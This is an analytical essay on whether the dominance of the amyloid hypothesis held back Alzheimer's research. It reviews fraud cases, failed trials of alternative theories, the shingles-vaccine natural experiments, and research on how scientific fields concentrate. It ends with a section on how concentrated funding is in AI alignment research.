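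For fraud to have kept the amyloid hypothesis dominant, the suspect work must also have supported it, and most of the prominent cases don't fit. Hardy counts only Lesné's as related to the hypothesis, which is slightly too strict, since some of Masliah's questioned images came from mice bred to model Alzheimer's. But Masliah was best known for research on Parkinson's, simufilam was supposed to work by repairing filamin A, and Tessier-Lavigne's 2009 paper offered an alternative to Aβ. Bad images have turned up in research on other mechanisms too. *Retraction* (2026) withdraws a 2022 paper about the enzyme PKCε after its authors failed to supply the original data.

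Piller has a better argument about scrutiny. He told Waters that the dominance of amyloid created a kind of groupthink, which made papers supporting it less likely to be checked carefully. The 2006 paper might be an example. But he also said reviewers weren't trained to spot altered images and rarely looked for them, which would let false papers through whatever theory they supported. The papers on filamin A and PKCε also passed review. A fair test would screen the images in a random sample of papers for and against the hypothesis, without telling the analysts which were which, then compare how many problems reviewers had missed in each group.

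Bart De Strooper accused Piller of extrapolating from a few cases to an entire field. When De Strooper complained to *Science*, the journal replied that nobody had successfully disputed the fundamental facts in Piller's stories. Both can be right, because accurate reports of individual cases don't prove that fraud set the field's direction.

Overstating the effect of fraud can also do harm. A clinician commenting on Alzforum described a patient who had begun to doubt his decision to take an anti-amyloid drug because of the scandals, and had heard from colleagues that participants were dropping out of trials. Patients have good reasons to hesitate, including the drugs' small benefits and the risk of brain swelling, but Lesné's blots aren't one of them. The lecanemab and donanemab trials measured what happened to people who took the drugs, and those results don't depend on whether Aβ∗56 exists.

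Herrup's opinion deserves more weight than Hardy's or Selkoe's, because blaming fraud would have helped his case against the theory. He believes NIH wasted money on the amyloid hypothesis, but that no "single charlatan" was responsible. Spichak (2022), in *Hyperbole, Misinfo*, quotes him as saying that none of the theory's many versions depends on Lesné's findings. If he is right, catching every altered image in 2006 would have spared other laboratories some wasted years, but amyloid would still have dominated the field.

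## Did other theories do better once they were tested?

Most drugs based on other theories have failed too. The amyloid drugs lecanemab and donanemab both succeeded in large confirmatory trials, but as of late 2026 no drug based on another theory has. Two findings are still promising. People who received a shingles vaccine developed dementia less often, and a drug that lowers the brain's production of tau may slow decline. How much the field lost by concentrating on amyloid depends on why the other drugs failed. The theories behind them may be wrong, or researchers may have tested them too late and too little.

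The table lists the main trials, all of which compared a drug with a placebo.

| Theory | Drug | People | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Valacyclovir | 120 | 78 weeks | Worse than placebo |
| Metabolism | Semaglutide, two trials | 3,808 | 104 weeks | No slowing of decline |
| Immunity | AL002 | 381 | up to 96 weeks | No slowing of decline |
| Inflammation | XPro1595 | 208 | 24 weeks | Missed its main goal |
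| Synapses | Bryostatin, latest trial | about 120 | 28 weeks | No improvement |
| Blood flow | AR1001 | 1,535 | 52 weeks | Missed its main goal |
| Tau | Diranersen | 416 | 76 weeks | Missed its main goal, but the lowest dose looked helpful |

### An antiviral drug

Ruth Itzhaki found herpes simplex virus in patients' brains in 1991, but the first trial of an antiviral drug for Alzheimer's did not start recruiting until 2018. *Valacyclovir Treatment of Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (2026) reports the results of that trial, VALAD. The participants had early Alzheimer's and antibodies that showed a past herpes infection. Half took valacyclovir, a common treatment for cold sores, and half took a placebo. After 78 weeks, the valacyclovir group had worsened by 10.9 points on the ADAS-Cog, a 70-point cognitive test, and the placebo group by 6.9. The margin of error for the difference runs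 from 1.0 to 6.8 points in favour of the placebo, so even a small benefit is unlikely.

Byford's *Cold sore drug shows no benefit for early Alzheimer's disease* reports that an accompanying editorial called it reasonable to assume that the reactivated virus does not contribute to symptoms. D.P. Devanand, who led the trial, was more cautious. In Columbia University's *Antiviral Treatment Fails to Slow Early-Stage Alzheimer's*, he said nobody knows whether long-term antiviral treatment could prevent the disease, because no trial has tested it. So the virus theory also has a strong claim and a weak one, and VALAD tested only the strong one. None of the trial's listed outcomes measured whether the drug suppressed the virus in the brain.

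NIH paid for VALAD together with the Alzheimer's Association, which had turned down Itzhaki's own application in 2004.

### A vaccine and a birthday

The best evidence for the infection theory concerns another herpes virus, varicella zoster, which causes chickenpox and can reactivate decades later as shingles. Comparing people vaccinated against shingles with unvaccinated people is unreliable, because healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated. CIDRAP's *Shingles vaccine may protect against dementia* describes a study of the newer shingles vaccine that had this problem, since its vaccinated group was slightly younger and seemed a little healthier.

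In Wales, an administrative rule made eligibility for a shingles vaccine almost random. From September 2013, the health service offered the older, live vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933, but never to anyone born earlier. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used the health records of 282,541 people to compare those born just before and just after that date. The vaccination rate was 0.01% among people born a week too early and 47.2% among those born a week after the cut-off, and there is little reason to expect the two groups to differ in any other way.

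Over seven years, being eligible lowered the chance of a new dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points. Fewer than half of the eligible people had the vaccine, so its effect on those who did must be larger:

effect of the vaccine = fall in dementia at the cut-off ÷ rise in vaccination at the cut-off

Dividing 1.3 by 0.47 gives a reduction of about 2.8 percentage points. Eyting and colleagues' main estimate, which uses a narrower range of birth dates, is 3.5 points, or a fifth fewer diagnoses. The range of uncertainty is 0.6 to 7.1 points, so the true benefit could be small or very large.

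The same method correctly showed that the vaccine prevents shingles. It showed no fall in dementia when applied to the same date in neighbouring birth years, and generally no effect on other common diseases. Another health programme with the same cut-off is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Similar birthday rules have allowed researchers to repeat the study elsewhere. *Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence* used records from 65 Australian general practices and also found fewer dementia diagnoses among eligible people. EMJ's *Shingles vaccine tied to fewer dementia diagnoses* describes a version in Ontario, where the birth-date cut-off was 1 January 1946. Loria (2026), in *New study suggests shingles vaccine may reduce or delay dementia risk*, reports that the Ontario study also found evidence of protection. Pascal Geldsetzer's group at Stanford took part in all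 these studies, so confirmation by other researchers would still be valuable.

The studies counted dementia of every kind, not just Alzheimer's, and live vaccines can affect the immune system in ways unrelated to the virus they target. The evidence that the vaccine prevents or delays dementia is therefore stronger than the evidence that a herpes virus causes Alzheimer's. A randomised trial could settle whether the vaccine has this effect, but Eyting and colleagues note that none of the vaccine's clinical trials had recorded dementia.

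### Metabolism, immunity, synapses and blood flow

Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, had the largest test of any alternative. In observational studies, people with diabetes who took drugs of this type developed dementia less often. Novo Nordisk then ran two trials, EVOKE and EVOKE+, in people with early Alzheimer's and confirmed amyloid. Together they enrolled more people than the main lecanemab and donanemab trials combined. After two years, people on semaglutide had declined as much on the CDR-SB as people on placebo, although some disease markers improved slightly. This failure is more informative than most because the trials were easily large enough to detect an effect the size of lecanemab's.

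Alector developed the antibody AL002 because of genetic evidence. The brain's immune cells carry a receptor called TREM2, and rare variants of its gene considerably raise the risk of Alzheimer's. AL002 activates the receptor, but it did not slow decline or improve the markers of disease that Alector measured.

INmune Bio's XPro1595 blocks an inflammatory signal, and the company tested it in participants who had signs of inflammation. The drug missed its main goal, a score on a set of cognitive tests. INmune pointed to a possible benefit in about 100 participants who had confirmed amyloid and more signs of inflammation. The trial lasted six months, which is a short time in which to detect any slowing of Alzheimer's.

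Bryostatin, Daniel Alkon's drug for preserving synapses, shows why such subgroups need a second trial. It first failed in about 150 people with advanced disease. Patients who were not taking memantine, a standard dementia drug, seemed to have benefited, so the developer ran another trial only in such patients. In that trial, bryostatin did no better than placebo. A third, longer trial also failed.

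AriBio now has a similar subgroup result for AR1001, a daily pill that relaxes blood vessels to increase blood flow to the brain. The result for all participants favoured the drug, but by too little to rule out chance, according to pharmaphorum. Among people who took AR1001 without other dementia drugs, decline was 31% slower than on placebo. AriBio plans to discuss the data with the FDA, but the histories of bryostatin and of solanezumab in mild disease suggest that the company should run another trial first.

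### Antibodies against tau

Tau was the best-supported alternative target, because tau tangles correlate with the severity of dementia much better than plaques do. Companies tried antibodies first, reasoning that abnormal tau spreads from cell to cell and that an antibody might intercept it between cells.

Four of these antibodies failed in 2020 and 2021: semorinemab in 457 people, gosuranemab in 654, tilavonemab in 453 and zagotenemab in 360. All four bind near the same end of the tau protein, and much of the tau that spreads may lack that end. If so, the four failures count as much less than four separate tests of the tau theory. Two later antibodies bind the middle of the protein. Bepranemab missed its main goal in 2024 but slowed the build-up of tau on scans, and Johnson & Johnson stopped testing posdinemab in 2025 when it failed to slow decline.

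In a second trial, in 272 people with more advanced disease, semorinemab slowed decline on the ADAS-Cog by about 42% but made no difference to daily functioning. Researchers treated this mismatch as a curiosity, but the next tau drug produced it too.

### Diranersen

Antibodies can reach only tau that has left the cell, but Biogen's diranersen acts earlier. To make tau, a cell copies the tau gene into messenger RNA and uses the copy as instructions. Diranersen is a short synthetic strand that binds to this copy, so the cell makes less tau. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord every three or six months.

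The phase 2 trial, CELIA, compared three dosing schedules with placebo in people with early Alzheimer's and confirmed amyloid. The table combines results from Meglio's *Anti-Tau Agent Diranersen Slows Cognitive Decline Across Multiple Endpoints* (2026) and Clinical Trials Arena's *Biogen stock drops after unveiling tau-targeting ASO data* (2026).

| Dose | People | CDR-SB compared with placebo at 76 weeks | Slowing |
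|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg every 24 weeks | 60 | 0.54 points better | 26% |
| 115 mg every 24 weeks | 115 | 0.28 better | 14% |
| 115 mg every 12 weeks | 116 | 0.18 better | 9% |

The drug lowered tau, the protein it targets. Tau in the spinal fluid fell by 50 to 65%, and scans of 131 participants showed less tau across the brain at every dose. All three doses also slowed decline on the ADAS-Cog by about 30 to 40%, but none made a difference on a scale of daily functioning.

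The dose pattern is a serious problem. CELIA's main goal was to show that higher doses work better, but the opposite happened. BioWorld's *Diranersen shines on clinical data in Celia trial* (2026) explains that Biogen chose this goal because higher doses had done better in an earlier, smaller trial. If lower tau helps patients, a dose that lowers it at least as much should help at least as much. The investigators suggest that 60 mg is close to an optimal dose, and they may be right, since the highest dose did cause the most serious side effects. But they proposed this after seeing the results, and BioCentury's *Biogen finds Alzheimer's path for tau ASO despite mixed data* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company could not explain the pattern.

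Chance could explain the 60 mg result. That group was the smallest, so its average was the most likely to be far from the true value. If scores varied about as much as they did in the lecanemab trial, the margin of error on the 0.54-point difference is about 0.7 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. The average benefit across everyone who took diranersen was smaller, about 0.3 points, or a 14% slowing of decline. The three doses also shared one placebo group. If those 115 people declined unusually fast, every dose would look better than it was.

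By 96 weeks the 60 mg group was 1.09 points ahead, a slowing of 38%. Volpe notes that this result comes from an open-label extension, in which everyone knows they are getting the drug. People from the placebo group had by then received one dose or none, so the comparison is still largely between treated and untreated people. The gap grew surprisingly fast. Judging by the published percentages, the placebo group worsened by about 0.8 points between weeks 76 and 96 and the 60 mg group by only about 0.2, which would be a slowing of roughly 70%, compared with 26% over the first 76 weeks. Diranersen may need time to work, but with only about 50 people left in the 60 mg group, a few unusual scores or dropouts could also explain the change.

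Diranersen's best dose therefore looks about as good as lecanemab, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Jessica Langbaum of the Banner Alzheimer's Institute, who wasn't involved in the trial, called it "quite promising if it were to hold up" (ABC News' *Experimental Alzheimer's drug shows some promise as researchers hunt new approaches* (2026)). Biogen plans to start a phase 3 trial in 2027.

### A hard disease, or unfair tests?

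Drugs against tau, inflammation and metabolic problems have mostly failed, as amyloid drugs did. This may mean that Alzheimer's is hard to treat by any route. If so, moving money from amyloid to these theories would probably have led to more failures, and patients lost little from the focus on amyloid. Critics of that focus can reply that researchers tested the alternatives late, tried few drugs for each, and mostly chose patients based on their amyloid.

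They are right that some tests came late, especially the antiviral trial, but others came early. The amyloid researcher Paul Aisen ran a trial of two anti-inflammatory drugs in 351 patients and reported in 2003 that neither slowed decline. The diabetes drug pioglitazone also failed, and late treatment can't explain why, because its trial enrolled healthy older people, though the very low dose might. Nobody could have tested AL002 much sooner, because geneticists linked its target, TREM2, to Alzheimer's only in 2012.

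The small number of attempts is a better objection. Suppose a theory is correct, but each drug based on it has only a 10% chance of success. Four such drugs would all fail about 66% of the time, while 20 would all fail only about 12% of the time. By the end of 2013, at least four amyloid drugs had failed in large trials. Anyone who gave up on amyloid then would have missed lecanemab. Most other targets have had fewer serious attempts than amyloid had by that point.

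Many of the trials were also too small to find a modest benefit. A trial like VALAD, with 60 people in each group, would detect an effect as large as lecanemab's only about one time in five, so lecanemab would probably have failed in a trial that size too. Of the trials in the first table, only those of semaglutide and AR1001 were large enough to have a good chance of detecting such an effect.

Selecting patients by amyloid matters less than critics suggest. If amyloid is only a by-product, patients who have it still have the disease, and a drug aimed at the real cause should help them. Selecting patients this way would hide a benefit mainly if the drug had to start before amyloid appeared, or if it worked best in people whose dementia had another cause. The shingles studies would have detected a benefit in either case, because they included people regardless of amyloid and counted every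 kind of dementia.

The failed trials are therefore strong evidence against semaglutide and substantial evidence against antivirals for people who already have symptoms. They are much weaker evidence against the theories about tau and immunity, or against the idea that preventing infection earlier in life could help.

### What did the focus on amyloid cost?

Alkon's claim that the field would otherwise be 10 or 15 years ahead is true only if some treatment works and researchers could have tested it that much earlier. No drug yet meets both conditions. Diranersen may work, but US regulators approved the first drug of its type for a nerve-cell disease, nusinersen, only in 2016. More funding for tau research might have brought diranersen forward by a few years, but probably not by ten.

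Neglecting the shingles vaccine could turn out to have done the most harm. US regulators approved the live vaccine in 2006. If the Welsh estimate is right, vaccinating a million 80-year-olds would prevent or delay about 35,000 dementia diagnoses over seven years, with a margin of error from 6,000 to 71,000. Researchers more interested in infection might have pressed the vaccine's developers to record dementia in their trials. But the developers had set out to study shingles, so the focus on amyloid was at most one reason they didn't.

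It is easier to establish that researchers lost time. Doctors have had valacyclovir since the mid-1990s, so a trial like VALAD could have started about 20 years earlier. It would probably have failed then too, but researchers could have moved on sooner to studying prevention. Lilly's third solanezumab trial enrolled enough people for 17 trials the size of VALAD. Trials that small can detect only large effects, but they are a cheap way to start on ideas that nobody has tested.

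On present evidence, the focus on amyloid probably delayed effective drugs by a few years at most, and answers about some of the alternatives by a decade or two. The estimate for drugs is less certain, because it assumes that no neglected idea would have led to a much better drug. It would rise somewhat if diranersen succeeded in phase 3, and could rise much more if a randomised trial confirmed the vaccine's effect.

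Success rates could also show whether the disease is hard to treat or the tests were unfair. The comparison should include only drugs that were shown to hit their target, in trials large enough to detect a modest benefit, with a similar number of attempts for each theory. If drugs against tau and inflammation keep failing under those conditions, the disease is hard to treat and the focus on amyloid did little harm. If they succeed after fewer attempts than amyloid drugs needed, researchers should have tested them sooner.

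## What does research on science say about how fields get stuck?

The accounts of Alzheimer's researchers who lost grants can't show how common their experience is in science. Economists and sociologists have tried to measure this using records of grants, papers and citations. Philosophers have used simple mathematical models to ask how much a field should concentrate on one theory.

### When a leading scientist dies

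The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by comparing 3,076 small subfields that had lost an eminent life scientist with 31,142 similar subfields that had not. The study covered 452 such scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

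After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Most of the increase came from newcomers to the subfield, not from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on the same central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine.

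Few of the stars could have kept outsiders out of the field directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH study section and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In support of this, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, but by only about 4% after the death of a less-cited one.

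A star's allies may have mattered too. Among the most-cited stars, outsiders published about 14% more when few of the star's co-authors had served on study sections, but they didn't publish more when many had. The second group is small, and stars with well-placed allies may differ in other ways.

This helps explain how Alzheimer's research could have narrowed without a cabal, because a dominant figure can deter outsiders without doing anything to stop them. But the typical subfield in the study had fewer than 80 papers when its star scientist died, and Alzheimer's research is far larger. The amyloid hypothesis also had many prominent supporters, so one death would have changed little.

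The newcomers in the study published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The study therefore doesn't show that science advances faster without its stars. Most of the effect also came from stars who died relatively young, which doesn't fit Planck's image of an old guard dying out.

### Reviewers and work close to their own

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) found that NIH reviewers are both better informed and more biased about research in their own area. To separate the two effects, she needed to know how good the rejected applications were. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains that applicants often propose work they have nearly finished and publish it even if NIH turns them down. She could therefore judge almost 100,000 applications, funded or not, by how often other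 scientists cited the papers that soon followed.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Permanent members of study sections serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members, who have similar qualifications. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. According to the draft, each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a substantial improvement in the application would have.

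But close reviewers were also better at recognising good work. The link between an application's quality and its chance of funding was over 50% stronger when at least one permanent member was close to the applicant. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. This loss is small, and in the published abstract she says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly" outweigh the harm from bias.

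Even this modest defence of expert reviewers depends on citations as a measure of quality. If most researchers in a field work on one theory, papers about it have more people to cite them, so a panel that favoured the theory would seem good at picking strong proposals. Li's results are good evidence that specialists can tell strong proposals from weak ones within their area, but weaker evidence that they choose well between competing theories.

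*Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (Makany and Zinovyeva, 2026) also supports using accomplished reviewers, though it doesn't test how close they are to a candidate's field. It studies the Italian committees that decide who may become a professor, whose members are drawn at random from a pool of volunteers. Committees whose members had stronger publication records approved fewer candidates, and those candidates went on to have more citations and promotions. The candidates they rejected went on to have fewer citations, so these committees weren't simply stricter. However, serving on a committee reduced a member's publications by about a fifth of a normal year's output.

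*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that specialists were harsher on work close to their own, which seems to contradict Li. The researchers ran a real grant competition at a US medical school and randomly assigned each of 142 reviewers about 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers and applicants didn't know one another's names. On a 10-point scale, reviewers whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose expertise was closest.

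Both results could be right. Specialists may notice more flaws in work they understand well, but still want grants to go to their own area. This preference would be stronger on an NIH panel, where members know who the applicants are and help to set the direction of their field. Neither study tests this explanation. If it is correct, an applicant with an unpopular theory is at a double disadvantage at NIH, because the panel probably includes nobody who would favour the work or recognise that it is unusually good.

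### Reviewers and novel proposals

Boudreau and colleagues also examined how reviewers scored novel proposals. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Reviewers gave moderately novel proposals higher scores than routine ones, but marked down the most novel fifth. This penalty did not clearly differ between specialists and other reviewers. If reviewers in general penalise highly novel proposals, replacing a panel's amyloid supporters with neutral outsiders wouldn't remove the penalty.

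The evidence for this penalty is weaker than the evidence on specialists, because experimenters can randomly assign reviewers but not novelty. After adjustment for the applicant's record, the topic and other features, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points below the least novel. Without adjustments the difference was only 0.25 points, small enough to be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. Most of them probably are worse, though a funder might still want to support some for the sake of the few that succeed.

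Who sits on the panel may also matter. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people judged 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm, and argues that varied expertise helps evaluators recognise innovation. However, a robotic arm is easier to judge than a theory of dementia, because engineers can build the arm and see whether it works.

### Does size freeze a field?

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that very large fields absorb new ideas less easily, even though more researchers should produce more of them. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The table shows their statistical models' predictions for a small field and a very large one. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on.

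| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons why fields get stuck. Readers with too much to read rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, so authors present their work as an extension of those papers. New ideas also arrive so fast that they compete for attention, and few have time to build a following. In large fields, the papers that do become famous mostly do so soon after publication.

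It is uncertain whether a field's size causes its ideas to settle or settled ideas cause the field to grow. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* acknowledges that a young field may explore until it finds a productive set of ideas, and then grow because of them. Chu and Evans found that size mattered even after accounting for the passage of time, but this doesn't rule out every explanation of that kind. The measure of disruption is also imperfect, because if authors in large fields cite more papers, they are more likely to cite a new paper and its predecessors together, which makes the new paper look less disruptive.

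The same papers may also stay famous simply because they were right. Alzheimer's research became more varied in at least one respect as it grew, since amyloid's share of the drug pipeline fell from a third to about a fifth over ten years. The study gives reason to doubt that a bigger budget alone will bring attention to neglected theories, but it doesn't show that growth entrenched amyloid.

### How citations can turn a claim into a fact

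In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how one claim about Aβ gained authority. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles, patients' muscles produce Aβ, which then damages them. Greenberg mapped 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations connecting them.

Among the early papers with relevant data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to these ten papers. Review articles and other papers without new data then cited one another, so support appeared to grow without new evidence. Some papers cited the claim as established fact when their source had only proposed it as a hypothesis. Greenberg also found the same distortions in successful NIH grant applications.

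None of this required anyone to lie or block a rival. An author saves time by copying a citation from a recent review, and the next reader sees one more paper supporting the claim. But Greenberg studied only one claim in a small field, so his study shows that this can happen, not how often it does.

Later work suggests that the bias in citations is widespread. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier studies and found that papers whose authors said they had confirmed their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many citations as those whose authors said they had not. Alzheimer's research doesn't clearly fit this pattern. In Daly and colleagues' sample of papers citing the 1992 amyloid article, those with negative conclusions received more citations a year than those with positive ones.

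### How should a field divide its effort?

These studies describe pressures towards concentration, but concentration isn't always a mistake. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that even if everyone agrees which theory is most likely to be true, a field may do better if some people work on another.

Suppose there are two theories, one with an 80% chance of being true and the other with a 20% chance, and exactly one of them is true. A theory can lead to a cure only if it is true and enough people work on it. If a true theory receives a share x of the field's effort, it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−kx). The number k reflects how much the whole field could achieve. If everyone worked on the true theory, they would succeed 95% of the time with k = 3, but only 63% of the time with k = 1. When the favourite gets x and its rival gets the rest:

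chance of a cure = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−kx)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−k(1−x)))

The first researchers on a theory add the most to its chances, and each later one adds less. The best split is the point at which one more researcher would add equally to either theory:

0.8 × e^(−kx) = 0.2 × e^(−k(1−x)), so x = ½ + ln 4 ÷ 2k

With k = 3, the best split is about 73% for the favourite and 27% for the rival. If k is below about 1.39, the formula gives the favourite more than 100%, so it should get everything.

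| Share of effort for the favourite | Chance of a cure, k = 1 | Chance of a cure, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 76% |
| 90% | 49% | 80% |
| 73% | 46% | 82% |
| 50% | 39% | 78% |

Putting everything into the favourite theory is the best choice in one column and the worst in the other, because returns diminish at different rates. A field that can barely afford to test one theory properly should concentrate its money, while a field that has already done the most useful work on its favourite should spread its money out. In the second case, small departures from the best split make little difference. Giving the favourite 90% instead of 73% lowers the chance of a cure by only about two percentage points.

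This gives some support to Paul Aisen's argument that NIH's small Alzheimer's budget justified its focus on the most promising studies. It also implies that this justification should have weakened as the budget grew. In this model, k rises in proportion to the total effort. NIH's annual spending on Alzheimer's grew almost eightfold between 2012 and 2026. If k was 1 at the start, and effort grew as fast as spending, the best share of effort for the favourite would have fallen from 100% to about 59%, even if nobody had lost confidence in it.

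The favourite's best share also falls as confidence in it drops. If failed trials reduce its chance of being true from 80% to 60%, its best share with k = 3 falls from 73% to about 57%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows k for Alzheimer's research. The model also leaves out the possibility that both theories are partly true, or that work on one helps the other.

Individual scientists may not divide themselves among theories in the way that is best for the field. If each works on the theory most likely to be true, they all choose the same one. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can help, because a scientist who joins a small group working on the less likely theory will share the credit with fewer people if it succeeds.

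Ambition doesn't always lead researchers to work on the rival theory, though. Suppose 100 researchers all work on the favourite, k is 3, and those who work on the successful theory share a prize equally. Each can expect 0.76% of the prize on average. Someone who switched to the rival would have only a 0.59% chance of winning the whole prize, so nobody would switch, although the field would do better if 27 of them did. In this example, researchers start to gain from switching only when k exceeds about 4. Below that, a funder would have to pay some of them to switch.

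### Can scientists share results too quickly?

Kitcher's problem takes each theory's chances of success as given, but researchers learn about a theory by working on it. If nobody works on a theory, nobody finds out whether they were wrong to reject it. Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

In his model, each scientist chooses between an established method whose success rate everyone knows and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever method currently looks better and shares the results with certain colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs and chooses again. When the new method was slightly better, communities in which everyone saw all the results settled faster than loosely connected ones, but more often settled on the worse method.

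Suppose, for example, that an old treatment helps 50% of patients and a new one helps 60%, but nobody knows this yet. Three teams each try the new treatment on ten patients and will abandon it if it helps fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that fewer than 15 of the 30 patients will improve and all three teams will give up. If each team sees only its own results, each has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only about 0.5%. Any team that continues will collect more data and may eventually persuade the others.

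Pooling gives each team a better estimate, but it also means they all make the same mistake at the same time. Zollman gave a real example in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in human stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes many of them.

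Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied by running Zollman's model with many different settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They found that limiting communication helped only when the community was small, each experiment produced little data and the two methods were nearly equal. In easier conditions, sharing everything was just as reliable and faster. In the example above, if each team had 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that pooled results would mislead everyone would fall well below one in a thousand, so keeping the teams apart would have almost no benefit.

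The reply is a good reason not to recommend secrecy to scientists in general. But Alzheimer's drug research may be one of the difficult cases. Even the best drugs have small benefits, a trial takes years, and most theories have had only a few serious tests, so one or two unlucky results could end work on a good idea.

Unlike Zollman's scientists, supporters of amyloid continued after repeated failures. But Zollman also found in 2010 that a community can keep testing competing methods if its members start with strong beliefs that a few bad results won't change. Ruth Itzhaki's persistence with the virus theory could serve this purpose, as could amyloid researchers' persistence before lecanemab succeeded. But in Zollman's model, every scientist can test the method they believe in. Itzhaki held on to her theory for decades without the money for a large trial, so her persistence kept the idea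 alive but produced little of the evidence that could have changed other people's minds.

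## How concentrated are funding and prestige in AI alignment research?

Much of the work on making AI systems pursue their intended aims concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers shape a model's behaviour through training, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Others try to explain what a model does from its internal computations (interpretability), or test what it can do and whether it misbehaves (evaluations). Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems that may deceive people or outperform them. Theorists use mathematics and philosophy to study how highly capable systems would behave.

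Alignment research could be concentrated in its funders, employers or ideas. Concentration in one doesn't imply concentration in the others, so a field with a single rich donor can still have dozens of research agendas. Estimates of concentration also depend heavily on what is counted, as the estimates of amyloid's share did.

### One large donor

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest charitable funder. It gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The table draws on Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in which a smaller funder estimates what each philanthropy gives to AI safety. AI safety is broader than alignment and also includes policy, security and training for newcomers.

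| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |

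Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, although its own giving more than doubles. All the shares can be combined into a single number:

effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one funder's share of the total. Ten equal funders would give 10, and a single funder would give 1. The result for AI safety philanthropy is about 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026.

The 2026 figure probably overstates the change. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June, and its programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Excluding the foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also now less independent of Coefficient. It used to distribute the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but in 2026 Moskovitz supplied $29 million of its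 main round. Without his contribution, the fund would have given about as much as in 2025.

Grant announcements can also make funding look more varied than it is. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI said the money came from "a diverse group of leading organizations" and named five. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the record of one of those grants, $28.7 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, which therefore seems to have supplied most of the total.

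### What companies and governments spend

The largest gap in the data is what AI companies spend on alignment, which they don't publish. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at companies, work in some sense on training models to behave well. If each cost $500,000 a year in pay and computing, that work alone would add $250 million to the 2025 total and lower Coefficient's share from 72% to 50%. If each cost $2 million, the share would be 26%. These costs are invented, but they show that the 72% is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

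Arb Research also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Their share of spending could be different, because a safety team may use much more or much less computing power per person than the rest of the company.

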